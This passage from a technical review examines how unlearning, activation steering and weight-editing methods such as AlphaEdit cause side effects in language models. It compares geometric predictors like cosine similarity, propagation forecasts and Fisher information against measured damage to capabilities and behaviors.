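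When a model trains on one token, the update to a weight matrix is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. For another text with activation a′, this update changes the matrix's output by an amount proportional to g(a·a′). A component that a and a′ share, such as one for "capital of a country", therefore carries the change from one text to the other.

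Sondej and Yang remove the common part before computing the update. They find the average activation on the forget texts and the 24 directions along which activations vary most, and project these out of a. They do the same to g with 36 directions. What remains should be specific to the fact. The projection affects only the update, so the model's own activations keep their common components.

They report 30 times less disruption than rival methods, but this mostly reflects their stopping rules. They stopped their own method when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1% and the others when it had risen by 3%, because the others had barely removed anything at 0.1%. Their search for the best layers gives a fairer comparison, because each version was allowed to raise the loss by the same 0.5%. They then retrained each model on related facts to see whether the forgotten ones would return. After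 this retraining, with the better-known of two unlearning objectives, accuracy on questions about cyberattacks was 57.2% without the projection and 43.7% with it. This is what we would expect if the causal claim were true, but the test doesn't show whether the projection helped remove more knowledge or made the removal last.

A second approach moves the clouds apart inside the model. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to the training objective that pulls each forget text towards a paraphrase of itself and away from retain texts. For a forget text f, its paraphrase f⁺ and a retain text r, the term is

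−2τ log σ((s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r)) / τ)

where s is the cosine between two texts' activations, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the term responds to differences. Adding this to SimNPO, a method that trains a model to avoid the forgotten answers, lowered the entanglement score from 20.2 to 5.9 on questions about invented authors. (They omit the factor of ½ from the VES formula, so their scores are half as large as Zhao and colleagues' would be.) Forgetting and general performance both improved.

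The results on news articles are less favorable. Entanglement fell from 92.2 to 11.1, but the score for retained knowledge also fell, from 0.478 to 0.424, while the forgetting score nearly doubled. Without a comparison at the same level of forgetting, we can't tell whether lower entanglement reduced the damage.

Tang and Khanna also tested whether moving the clouds apart helps beyond the effect of extra training. They first trained a model for five epochs (passes through the data) to push the clouds apart, with no term that directly rewarded forgetting, and then ran ordinary SimNPO for ten epochs. The combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for 15 epochs of SimNPO alone. With another method, NPO, the corresponding scores were 0.704 and 0.654.

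This shows that the first stage helps, but part of the later gain may come from forgetting that the first stage had already caused. Before SimNPO began, a measure of how easily the model reproduces the forgotten text had fallen from 0.890 to 0.434, and general performance had fallen from 0.666 to 0.637.

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method. The first stage removes the forget set while protecting only the less related retained examples. The second restores performance on the closely related ones with updates that avoid undoing the removal. Cheng, Liu and colleagues report better forgetting and better retention than earlier methods. This suggests that closely related examples need special protection, but the method changes too much at once to test whether overlap caused the damage.

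These methods mostly remove knowledge, and trained behaviors may be harder to separate. The projection assumes that what texts have in common is irrelevant to the target. This is reasonable for a fact about a virus, which comes up in few texts. Sondej and Yang warn that it may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which can appear in many kinds of text. Flattery poses the same problem. A model can flatter a user about a poem, a business plan or a proof, and the components common to those cases may be the ones a developer wants to remove.

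## Behavior directions: what their angles and downstream effects predict

Flattery is hard to separate from other abilities by topic, because a model can flatter a user about almost anything. But if one direction in the residual stream controls flattery, a developer can compare that direction with the ones the model uses for arithmetic or coding. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

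Experiments from 2026 show that a low cosine between two behaviors' directions is weak evidence that changing one behavior will leave the other unchanged, although researchers often make that inference. The same experiments show that following a direction through the model's later layers predicts the effect somewhat better.

### Projecting out one direction

Suppose a model does arithmetic partly by measuring how far the activation h points along a unit vector w. Call this measurement, w·h, the reading. A developer then projects out the flattery direction r, which replaces h with h − (r·h)r. The new reading is

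w·(h − (r·h)r) = w·h − (r·h)(w·r)

so it falls by (r·h)(w·r). Since both vectors have length one, w·r is the cosine of the angle between them. The other factor, r·h, measures how active the flattery direction is on the text in question. The damage therefore depends on both. Here are some invented numbers for an arithmetic question on which the original reading is 10:

| Cosine between w and r | Activity of r on arithmetic | Fall in the reading | New reading |
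|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 7 |

The last direction does three times as much damage as the one above it, although its cosine is a fifth as large, so ranking the two by angle alone would put them in the wrong order.

A flattery direction can be very active on arithmetic even if the model never flatters anyone there. The direction is the difference between two groups' average activations, so activity that both groups share cancels out. A developer therefore has to measure r·h separately on the kinds of text that matter. r·h may be positive on some texts and negative on others, so the changes can cancel in the average even though each one disturbs an answer. Averaging the squared changes avoids this and gives (w·r)² times the average of (r·h)².

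A real model takes a vast number of readings, and nobody has a list of them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, deal with this by averaging. If an intervention changes h to x, they define collateral damage as the expected value of (f·(x − h))² over all the other meaningful directions f. This equals

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Because the directions f are unknown, they use the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text instead, so a change costs more along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. They designed the measure for steering that keeps an activation's length the same, but it is easy to apply to a projection. There x − h is −(r·h)r, and the formula gives (r·h)² on the current text times the average of (r·h)² on ordinary text. A developer can calculate both before removing anything.

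On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks. Steering strength probably explains part of this correlation, since stronger steering should both raise the measure and lower accuracy. The correlation doesn't show how well the measure would distinguish between two directions applied at equal strength.

### When orthogonal directions still interact

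The derivation assumes that the model reads the activations at the same point where the developer projects them. In practice, several layers usually separate the two points, and these layers can mix directions that were orthogonal at the start.

Suppose w·r is 0, an activation h has a component of 3 along r and 5 along w, and a neuron in the next layer outputs r·h − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron outputs 2 and adds it along w, so a later layer reads 7. If the developer projects out r, the neuron outputs 0 and the later layer reads 5. The formula predicts no change because it doesn't include the neuron's effect.

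Interference can occur without such a neuron because most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose an activation consists of a component of 3 along r and a component of 4 along w, which is orthogonal to r. Its length is 5, so after rescaling to length one, its component along w is 0.8. Removing the component along r reduces the length to 4, so the rescaled component along w becomes 1, which is 25% larger.

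*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention.

This limits what developers can gain by deliberately making directions orthogonal. They do this by subtracting r's component along w, leaving r − (r·w)w, but the removed component may contribute to the behavior. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the cosines between directions for five personality traits ranged from −0.55 to 0.68. For the closest pair, extraversion and openness, the subtraction leaves a vector only 73% as long as the original. Forcing all five directions to be orthogonal substantially weakened their effect on the model's behavior. The paper's explanation is that removing the shared components pushes the directions away from activations that the model naturally produces.

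*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends orthogonal directions for steering several traits at once but reports that some interference remains. When the traits were warmth and sycophancy, almost no training examples appeared warm without also appearing sycophantic, even with orthogonal directions. Vector subtraction alone can't supply those missing examples.

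A similar problem arises when a developer wants a model to stop changing its answer when users merely object, but still change it when they offer good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) treats these as two behaviors with separate directions and tries making the directions orthogonal. The test is preliminary and uses a single multiple-choice dataset, so it doesn't show whether the approach works in conversation.

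### Measuring side effects among 67 behaviors

To find out how well angles predict side effects in general, a researcher needs measured effects for many pairs of behaviors. Ong and colleagues built such a table for each of three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They computed a direction for each of the 67 behaviors from about 50 pairs of prompts.
2. They steered the model along each direction at one layer near the middle. They used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six settings that included coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four texts at each of five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent.
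3. Another language model graded every text on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to show how a behavior's grade changed with the strength of steering. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied by the range of strengths.

The result is one entry in the table, the total change in behavior B over the usable range of steering for behavior A. The effect of B on A is a separate entry.

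Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only nine. The largest side effect in that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative from steering towards clear explanations of policy. When they rebuilt the tables from separate halves of the prompts, the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

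As in the knockout studies, a count of affected traits overstates how many separate things changed. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each table. It ran from behaviors such as initiative and giving examples at one end to punchy writing and minimal answers at the other, so a direction that makes a model elaborate more will change many grades at once. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, so it explains only part of the results.

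They also found that two behaviors often affect each other in opposite directions. Of the pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves for at least 95% of the opposite-sign pairs.

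### Why cosine similarity can't predict opposite effects

The angle from A to B is the same as the angle from B to A, so a forecast based on it, or on any other symmetric measure of similarity, must predict that A affects B the same way B affects A. If the two effects have opposite signs, the forecast will get only one sign right.

Opposite effects are possible because the direction that produces a behavior can differ from the direction along which the behavior shows up. Take an invented case with two dimensions:

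| Behavior | Steering adds | The grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.3) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.3, 1) |

Steering along A raises A's grade by 1 and B's by 0.3. Steering along B raises B's grade by 1 and lowers A's by 0.3. The two steering directions are orthogonal, so their cosine predicts no effect on the other behavior in either case.

Three types of abstention, in which a model declines to answer, show a similar asymmetry. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* computes separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things the model doesn't know, and harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model abstained on unknown things but not on harmful requests. Steering along either of the other directions affected abstention on both of the types it wasn't computed for. For example, the model originally said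 it didn't recall an invented film character, but it named an actress who supposedly played the character after the harmful-request direction was subtracted.

The cosines between the most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19, with the lowest between ambiguity and harmful requests. This fits the ambiguity direction's lack of effect on responses to harmful requests, but cosine is symmetric, and the harmful-request direction did affect how the model handled ambiguity. The behaviors' starting points may explain some of this asymmetry. The model already declined every harmful request in the test, so adding a direction could not raise the refusal rate, and its refusals may have been too strong for a modest subtraction to change.

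Asymmetry alone doesn't explain why cosine similarity predicts effects so poorly. If a quarter of mutual pairs have opposite effects, a symmetric measure could still get the sign right in seven out of eight cases. Ong and colleagues tested cosine similarity by hiding all of one behavior's effects, fitting a line to the remaining pairs, and predicting the hidden effects from that line. It explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen.

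They also tried five variants of cosine similarity. Whitening, which gives less weight to dimensions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, worked best for the Gemma models, where it explained 21.5% and 23.2% of the variance. Plain cosine remained best for Qwen. A developer would not know which variant to choose without first measuring the side effects. In a smaller experiment that steered each behavior at its own layer, cosine similarity explained nothing.

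Another difficulty is that a behavior may not have one correct direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a random orthogonal vector to a steering direction hardly changed its effect on formality, politeness or sentiment. With ten random vectors for each trait, the average difference was less than 0.15 standard deviations. If the original and random vectors are equally long, their sum is 45 degrees from the original. The sum's cosine with a third direction would typically be about 30% smaller than the original's, for example 0.28 instead of 0.40, even though the two steer almost equally well.

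Cosine similarity sometimes predicts side effects correctly. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, as the positive correlation between the two traits suggested. The increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. However, this is only one pair of traits, and the tables from Ong and colleagues contain thousands of pairs.

### Following a direction through the model

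Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently. It needs only the original model and 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary texts that the model has written, with no steering. The grading model scores each text on all 67 behaviors, and three more steps produce the forecast.

First, they train a probe for each behavior j, including behaviors that steering can't control. The probe is a vector p_j whose product with the activation four or five layers after the steered layer predicts the behavior's grade.

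Second, they fit a matrix P that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the steered layer. P is a linear approximation of how the layers in between transform activations on ordinary text.

Third, they multiply the steering direction v_i by P to estimate what it will have become by the later layer, and then apply the probe:

predicted effect of i on j = (Pv_i)·p_j

The sign of the forecast predicts whether behavior j will increase or decrease. In the example with the extra neuron, P could capture some of the connection from r to w, so the forecast would no longer be zero. Because v_i and p_j are different kinds of vector, swapping behaviors i and j can change the forecast.

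The table below shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a held-out direction. Each figure is an average rank correlation with the measured effects.

| Method | Information required | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | Directions and ordinary text | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probes without P | Ordinary text | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
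| Probes with P | Ordinary text | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behavior | Measured side effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | Repeated measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast is the best of the four that a developer could use before steering anything, but it is still far below the limit. A developer who has already measured other behaviors on the same model would get better predictions by copying the results for the most similar one. When the test instead hid an affected behavior, the full forecast was no better than the whitened cosine on the Gemma models.

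Among the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the sign right for 68% in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth right, and a comparison on matched cases found no statistically significant difference between the two methods. The forecast clearly ranks side effects better than plain cosine similarity does, but this experiment doesn't show that it predicts their signs better. The forecast also covers more cases, because cosine similarity needs a working steering direction for both behaviors.

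The forecast is also poor at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviors it ranked highest for each direction, only 25% to 34% had effects among the largest tenth. Picking the behaviors that had changed most on average when other directions were steered raised this to between 42% and 54%. Which behavior was affected accounted for 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, while which one was steered accounted for 5% to 15%. A developer could therefore use a few steering experiments to measure how sensitive each behavior is, and use the propagation forecast to predict the sign of each effect.

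The figures in the table cover only the 37 to 46 behaviors, out of 67, for which the probes worked well. With all 67, the correlations dropped to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27, and in Gemma-3-12B the probes did slightly better without P.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the probes to the measured change in activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, little better than the forecast. When they instead trained the readout vectors on measured side effects, the correlations for unseen directions rose to 0.65–0.70. The activations evidently contain information about side effects that probes trained on ordinary text miss. A probe learns what tends to accompany a behavior, which may not be what changes when steering causes that behavior.

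Sometimes a developer only needs to know which of several directions will disturb the model most overall. The length of Pv_i, the direction after it has passed through the later layers, ranked the directions by total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. These figures are somewhat inflated because Ong and colleagues steered disruptive directions less strongly to keep the text coherent. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant. A total based on cosines did equally well on the first model, better on the second (0.84) and worse on the third (0.34). Geometry may therefore predict how disruptive a direction is in general better than it predicts which behaviors the direction will disturb.

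### From changed behavior to lost capability

A model that elaborates more or discloses more uncertainty is not necessarily less capable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj measured capability directly in four models with seven or eight billion parameters, across seven behaviors including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

For each behavior, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then looked for the steering strength that had the greatest effect while keeping lost accuracy within a limit on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). Even the pessimistic end of each estimate's confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Plotting the best achievable effect against the permitted loss gives what the paper calls a behavior–capability frontier. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

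Gains in behavior were strongly correlated between the first and second tests (0.945), but capability was less predictable. With a limit of one percentage point on capability loss, 32 of 56 searches found no acceptable strength, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed the second test for both behavior and capability. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Raising the limit to five points helped little, with 43 of 56 passing. Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to the small number of questions, which makes the confidence intervals wide.

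Settings that met the three-point limit on the protected benchmarks still reduced performance elsewhere. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, so the loss was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings when each was considered separately. The average loss is stronger evidence, and it is consistent with the result for the edited OLMo-2, which also lost arithmetic ability while its other scores hardly changed.

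The size of the push predicted these losses better than anything in the paper's study of angles. Its size relative to the typical length of an activation had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss in predicting Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss in mathematics. This helps a developer choose how strong to make an intervention, but not determine which of two equally strong interventions is safer.

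Raj tested angles only against effects on behavior. Raj compared the cosine between two behaviors' directions with the effect that steering the first behavior had on the second, for every ordered pair of the seven behaviors at seven depths in all four models. Each steering vector was 20% as long as a typical activation. Across the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation was 0.290, which is highly unlikely to be due to chance. It was positive in every model, ranging from 0.214 to 0.372.

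When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosines and effects, the correlation fell to 0.042, no better than chance. The angle between two directions therefore helped somewhat in predicting whether a behavior would increase or decrease, but hardly at all in predicting by how much. The same was broadly true in Ong and colleagues' data, where the size of an effect depended mainly on which behavior was affected. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the models, where they averaged 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths.

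### How easily a feature steers

One of the stronger results for geometry concerns how hard a feature must be pushed to change behavior, not what removing a behavior damages. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal. For each feature, they looked for the smallest push that raised the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. They compared the size of that push with how crowded the feature's surroundings were, measured by the feature's average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors in the autoencoder's dictionary.

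Features in more crowded surroundings tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, but no stronger than −0.220 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, geometry helped separate features that could reach the threshold from those that couldn't, but it did not predict which of the reachable features needed a larger push.

Steering along one feature also steers along any neighbor that points in a similar direction. If the neighbors also promote refusal, they add to the effect. In the Gemma layer with the strongest result, the neighbors of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer.

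None of this measures effects on unrelated capabilities such as arithmetic or coding, which Khan and colleagues leave to future work. A crowded feature needs a smaller push, which should reduce damage, but each unit of that push moves more neighbors, some of which may have nothing to do with refusal. Predicting collateral damage would require comparing features at strengths that produce the same intended effect, then testing the model on unrelated tasks.

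### From steering to permanent removal

Most of this evidence comes from steering, but a developer who wants to remove a behavior will usually project out its direction or change the weights. In the derivation's notation, steering by αr changes the arithmetic reading by α(w·r) for every text, while projection changes it by −(r·h)(w·r), which depends on the text.

If m is the average of r·h over the texts of interest, a projection subtracts

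(r·h)r = mr + (r·h − m)r

The first part is ordinary steering with a strength of −m. The second removes whatever the model encoded in differences in r·h between texts. A forecast made for steering should work about as well for projection when those differences are small, but it leaves out part of the damage when they are large. A developer can check which case applies by measuring how much r·h varies across ordinary text.

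Projection can also change activations much more than the steering in these experiments did. Ong and colleagues set their strengths as fractions of a typical activation's length, and in Gemma-3-4B no direction was steered above 0.06. If an activation has a cosine of 0.3 with r, projecting out r removes a component 0.3 times the activation's length, which is five times that maximum. Even within the range they tested, the change in grades was nonlinear more often than chance would explain, so a linear forecast could become much less accurate at five times the strength.

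Sometimes the error goes the other way, and steering has an effect where removal has none. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a tiny artificial network whose true features were known. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 22 true features had a close match in the dictionary, but for 17 of them the match never became active when the feature was present. Some of these inactive matches had cosines above 0.99. Ablating them did nothing because there was no activity to remove. Yet for five pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions, steering along the same matches strongly changed the network's output, so predicting the effects of ablation from those of steering would have given the wrong answer. In a well-trained autoencoder, only two of the 22 features had inactive matches.

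A developer can make a projection permanent by removing the component along r from everything that writes to the residual stream, including each layer's output weights. The edited model then computes the same thing as the original with r projected out at every step, so a forecast for the full projection also applies to the edited model. That forecast has to cover every layer, whereas the one from Ong and colleagues follows a single push through four or five layers.

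Unlearning is less like steering, because training can change many directions at once, as well as how later layers respond to them. The matrix P and the probes describe the original model, so they become less reliable as the weights change.

Neither Ong and colleagues nor Raj tested a forecast against a permanent removal. The 52 of Ong and colleagues' directions that worked in Gemma-3-4B would be a good starting point. A researcher could project out each one, test the resulting models on arithmetic, coding and factual recall, and compare the losses with forecasts made from the original model. Because a projection has no strength to vary, each direction would need one set of tests instead of five.

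## Protected directions and loss curvature: estimating damage from the weights

A developer who edits a weight matrix directly knows the whole change before applying it, so they should be able to compute some of the damage in advance from the change and measurements of the original model. They can check whether the change alters the matrix's outputs for the inputs it normally receives, or estimate how strongly the model's predictions respond to each weight.

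### Edits that should leave everything else alone

Suppose a matrix W receives a key k, the vector of activations that identifies a subject, and outputs Wk. If a developer adds a change Δ, the output becomes Wk + Δk. When Δk is zero, the output for that key can't change, however large Δ is. With all the keys worth preserving as the columns of a matrix K₀, the condition is

ΔK₀ = 0

and the changes that satisfy it form the null space of K₀.

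In an invented example with one output and two inputs, the preserved key is (1, 0) and the planned change is (3, 2), which would shift that key's output by 3. Projecting the change into the null space removes its first component and leaves (0, 2). The preserved key's output now stays the same, but the output for a new key, (1, 1), still shifts by 2.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, turned this idea into an editing method with four steps:

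1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the preserved keys use that direction.
3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, put the remaining ones into the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ.
4. Find the change of the form ΔP that best fits the new facts, with a penalty on its size and another on disturbing earlier edits.

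If the remaining eigenvalues are all zero, then ΔPK₀ = 0 and the preserved outputs stay exactly the same. Fang and colleagues present this as a proof that editing leaves the preserved knowledge intact. They also report that adding the projection, which takes one line of code, improved existing methods by 36.7% on average.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and a neighborhood score of 67.9%, compared with 51.6%. The unedited model's neighborhood score was 89.5%, so even in the original experiment the edits considerably damaged knowledge of similar subjects. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only the sampled keys, which need not include the neighbors of an edited fact.

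### Why the null space leaks

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) argues that the premise fails even for the sampled keys. There are far more keys than dimensions, and together they usually span every direction at least weakly. The only change that satisfies ΔK₀ = 0 is then Δ = 0. AlphaEdit can make edits only because it treats small eigenvalues as zero.

If we add a second preserved key, (1, 0.1), to the invented case, no direction is at right angles to both keys. The eigenvalues are about 2.005 and 0.005. The smaller one is below the cutoff of 0.01, so AlphaEdit would leave its direction open for editing. A change of length 1 along that direction would shift one preserved output up by about 0.05 and the other down by the same amount. A hundred such edits in the same direction would shift each output by about 5.

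Liu and colleagues call the size of ΔK₀ *knowledge leakage*. In Llama-3-8B, leakage grew steadily over 2,000 AlphaEdit edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. Like the key overlap in ROME's formula, it is a geometric predictor that covers only one layer.

BetaEdit restores the penalty on disturbing K₀ that AlphaEdit dropped, and periodically recalculates the projection so that it also covers earlier edits. The table shows success rates on CounterFact, with edits made one at a time. An edit succeeds only if the new answer is the most likely of all possible answers, so a collapsed model scores zero.

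| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

Leakage explains only part of the damage. After 5,000 edits, Llama scored 59.0 on MMLU with the full method but 10.0 without the leakage penalty. It also scored 10.0 when Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but left earlier edits out of the projection. They prove that accounting for earlier edits keeps the accumulated weight change smaller if the edits don't conflict. In their experiments, models broke down once that change had grown large.

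The protection also depends on edits having distinct keys. Attaching each edit to the last word of the prompt (often a common word such as "is") instead of the subject's name reduced success on Llama after only 300 edits from 96.8% to 54.7%.

### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, first repeated the original experiment. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, they measured 99.3% success and a neighborhood score of 69.0%, close to the published figures. They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models, in batches of 100, and tested general abilities after every 1,000 edits.

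The decline was mostly gradual and differed widely between models. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after the first 5,000 edits. GPT-J's scores fell much less, though several of them started lower and had less room to fall.

One of the extra tests, XSTest, is relevant to safety training because it checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama-3-8B's score was stable for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The edits were all about facts, so they damaged a trained behavior that nobody had tried to change.

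After 5,000 edits, success on CounterFact was 48% to 49% in all four models, close to chance, but after 10,000 it was back to 97.8% in GPT-J. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation went wrong. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, when the scores based on answer probabilities still looked normal. A fault in the released code explains part of the incoherence, but the incoherence remained after they worked around the fault.

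AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 45.3% of edits succeeded, possibly because Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit's calculation assumes no rescaling. The failure on Phi-3 is less informative because the unedited model showed almost no preference for the right answers in this test.

### How much work the projection does

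If AlphaEdit's projection does not fully protect the chosen directions, something else must explain why the method keeps working through thousands of edits. Yang and colleagues found that the projection matrix P in Llama-3-8B was almost the identity matrix, so it barely altered the edits. Only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff for protection. Switching off the projection hardly changed success, generalization and neighborhood scores over most of the range they tested.

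The penalty on the size of each edit mattered much more. At a strength of 0.00001, the edits grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 0.0001 their size spiked occasionally, and at 0.001 or above it stayed bounded. The exact strength made little difference between 0.001 and 1, where the average of Llama's three scores varied by only 0.8 points.

A lower cutoff, which makes the projection remove more directions, improved the neighborhood score but sharply reduced success and generalization. The removed directions evidently carry some of the information needed for the new facts.

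The projection may do slightly more than Yang and colleagues conclude. In a separate test, they used a size penalty of 0.001 with no projection, which should be almost the same as AlphaEdit at that strength. The neighborhood score was 72.2% without the projection and 75.0% with it, a larger gap than the variation they found between repeated runs.

These studies all found that AlphaEdit's guarantee doesn't hold in practice, and two of them link collapse to the growing size of the weight changes. Their results differ on when the damage appears. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B had collapsed by 5,000 edits, while Suresh and Hariharan found a slower decline on most general tests. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) found that MMLU accuracy had fallen from 69.5% to 47.4% after only 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit.

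Differences in procedure probably explain much of this. Applying 5,000 edits one at a time changes the weights 5,000 times, but applying them in batches of 100 changes the weights only 50 times. The studies' results also differ on whether AlphaEdit is better than MEMIT on Llama. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, MEMIT kept a record of earlier edits, which may be why it outlasted AlphaEdit. A forecast based only on the number of edits would miss these differences.

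### From a weight change to a change in predictions

Leakage treats every shift in a layer's output as equally harmful. A better estimate would measure the effect on the model's final predictions.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives to the next token y after a text x, and p_δ(y|x) the probability after a change δ to its weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predictions have moved:

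D(δ) = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p_δ(y|x)]

It is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. This makes δ = 0 a minimum, where the slope is zero. For small changes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F is the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. To find it, write s for the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. Differentiating log p(y|x) twice gives ∇²p/p − ssᵀ. Multiplying by −p and adding up over all tokens gives

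−Σ_y ∇²p + Σ_y p ssᵀ

The first sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The remaining term is the expected value of ssᵀ, and averaging it over texts gives the Fisher information. Yang and colleagues use this derivation to justify FisherEdit, which replaces AlphaEdit's projection with a penalty on changing sensitive weights.

If we ignore interactions between weights, the estimate is half of each squared change times that weight's Fisher value, added up over all the weights. Take two weights with Fisher values of 100 and 1, and change each by 0.1:

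½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005

The total is 0.505, and 99% of it comes from the first weight. The second weight would have to change by 1, ten times as much, to have the same effect. A shift of 0.505 means that the tokens the original model would have chosen now have about 60% of their former probability, on geometric average.

### Interactions between weights

The full matrix F is too large to compute for a language model. A single MLP matrix can have tens of millions of weights, so its F would have hundreds of trillions of entries. FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal, which has one value per weight. Yang and colleagues estimate it by averaging the squared gradients over 1,000 MMLU questions.

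The diagonal leaves out interactions, and these can be large. Suppose two weights both have a Fisher value of 100, and the entry of F that links them is −99, so that increases in the two nearly cancel. If both rise by 0.1, the full formula gives

½ (1 + 1 − 1.98) = 0.01

The diagonal estimate is 1, which is a hundred times too high. If one weight rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the full formula gives 1.99, but the diagonal estimate is still 1, about half of that.

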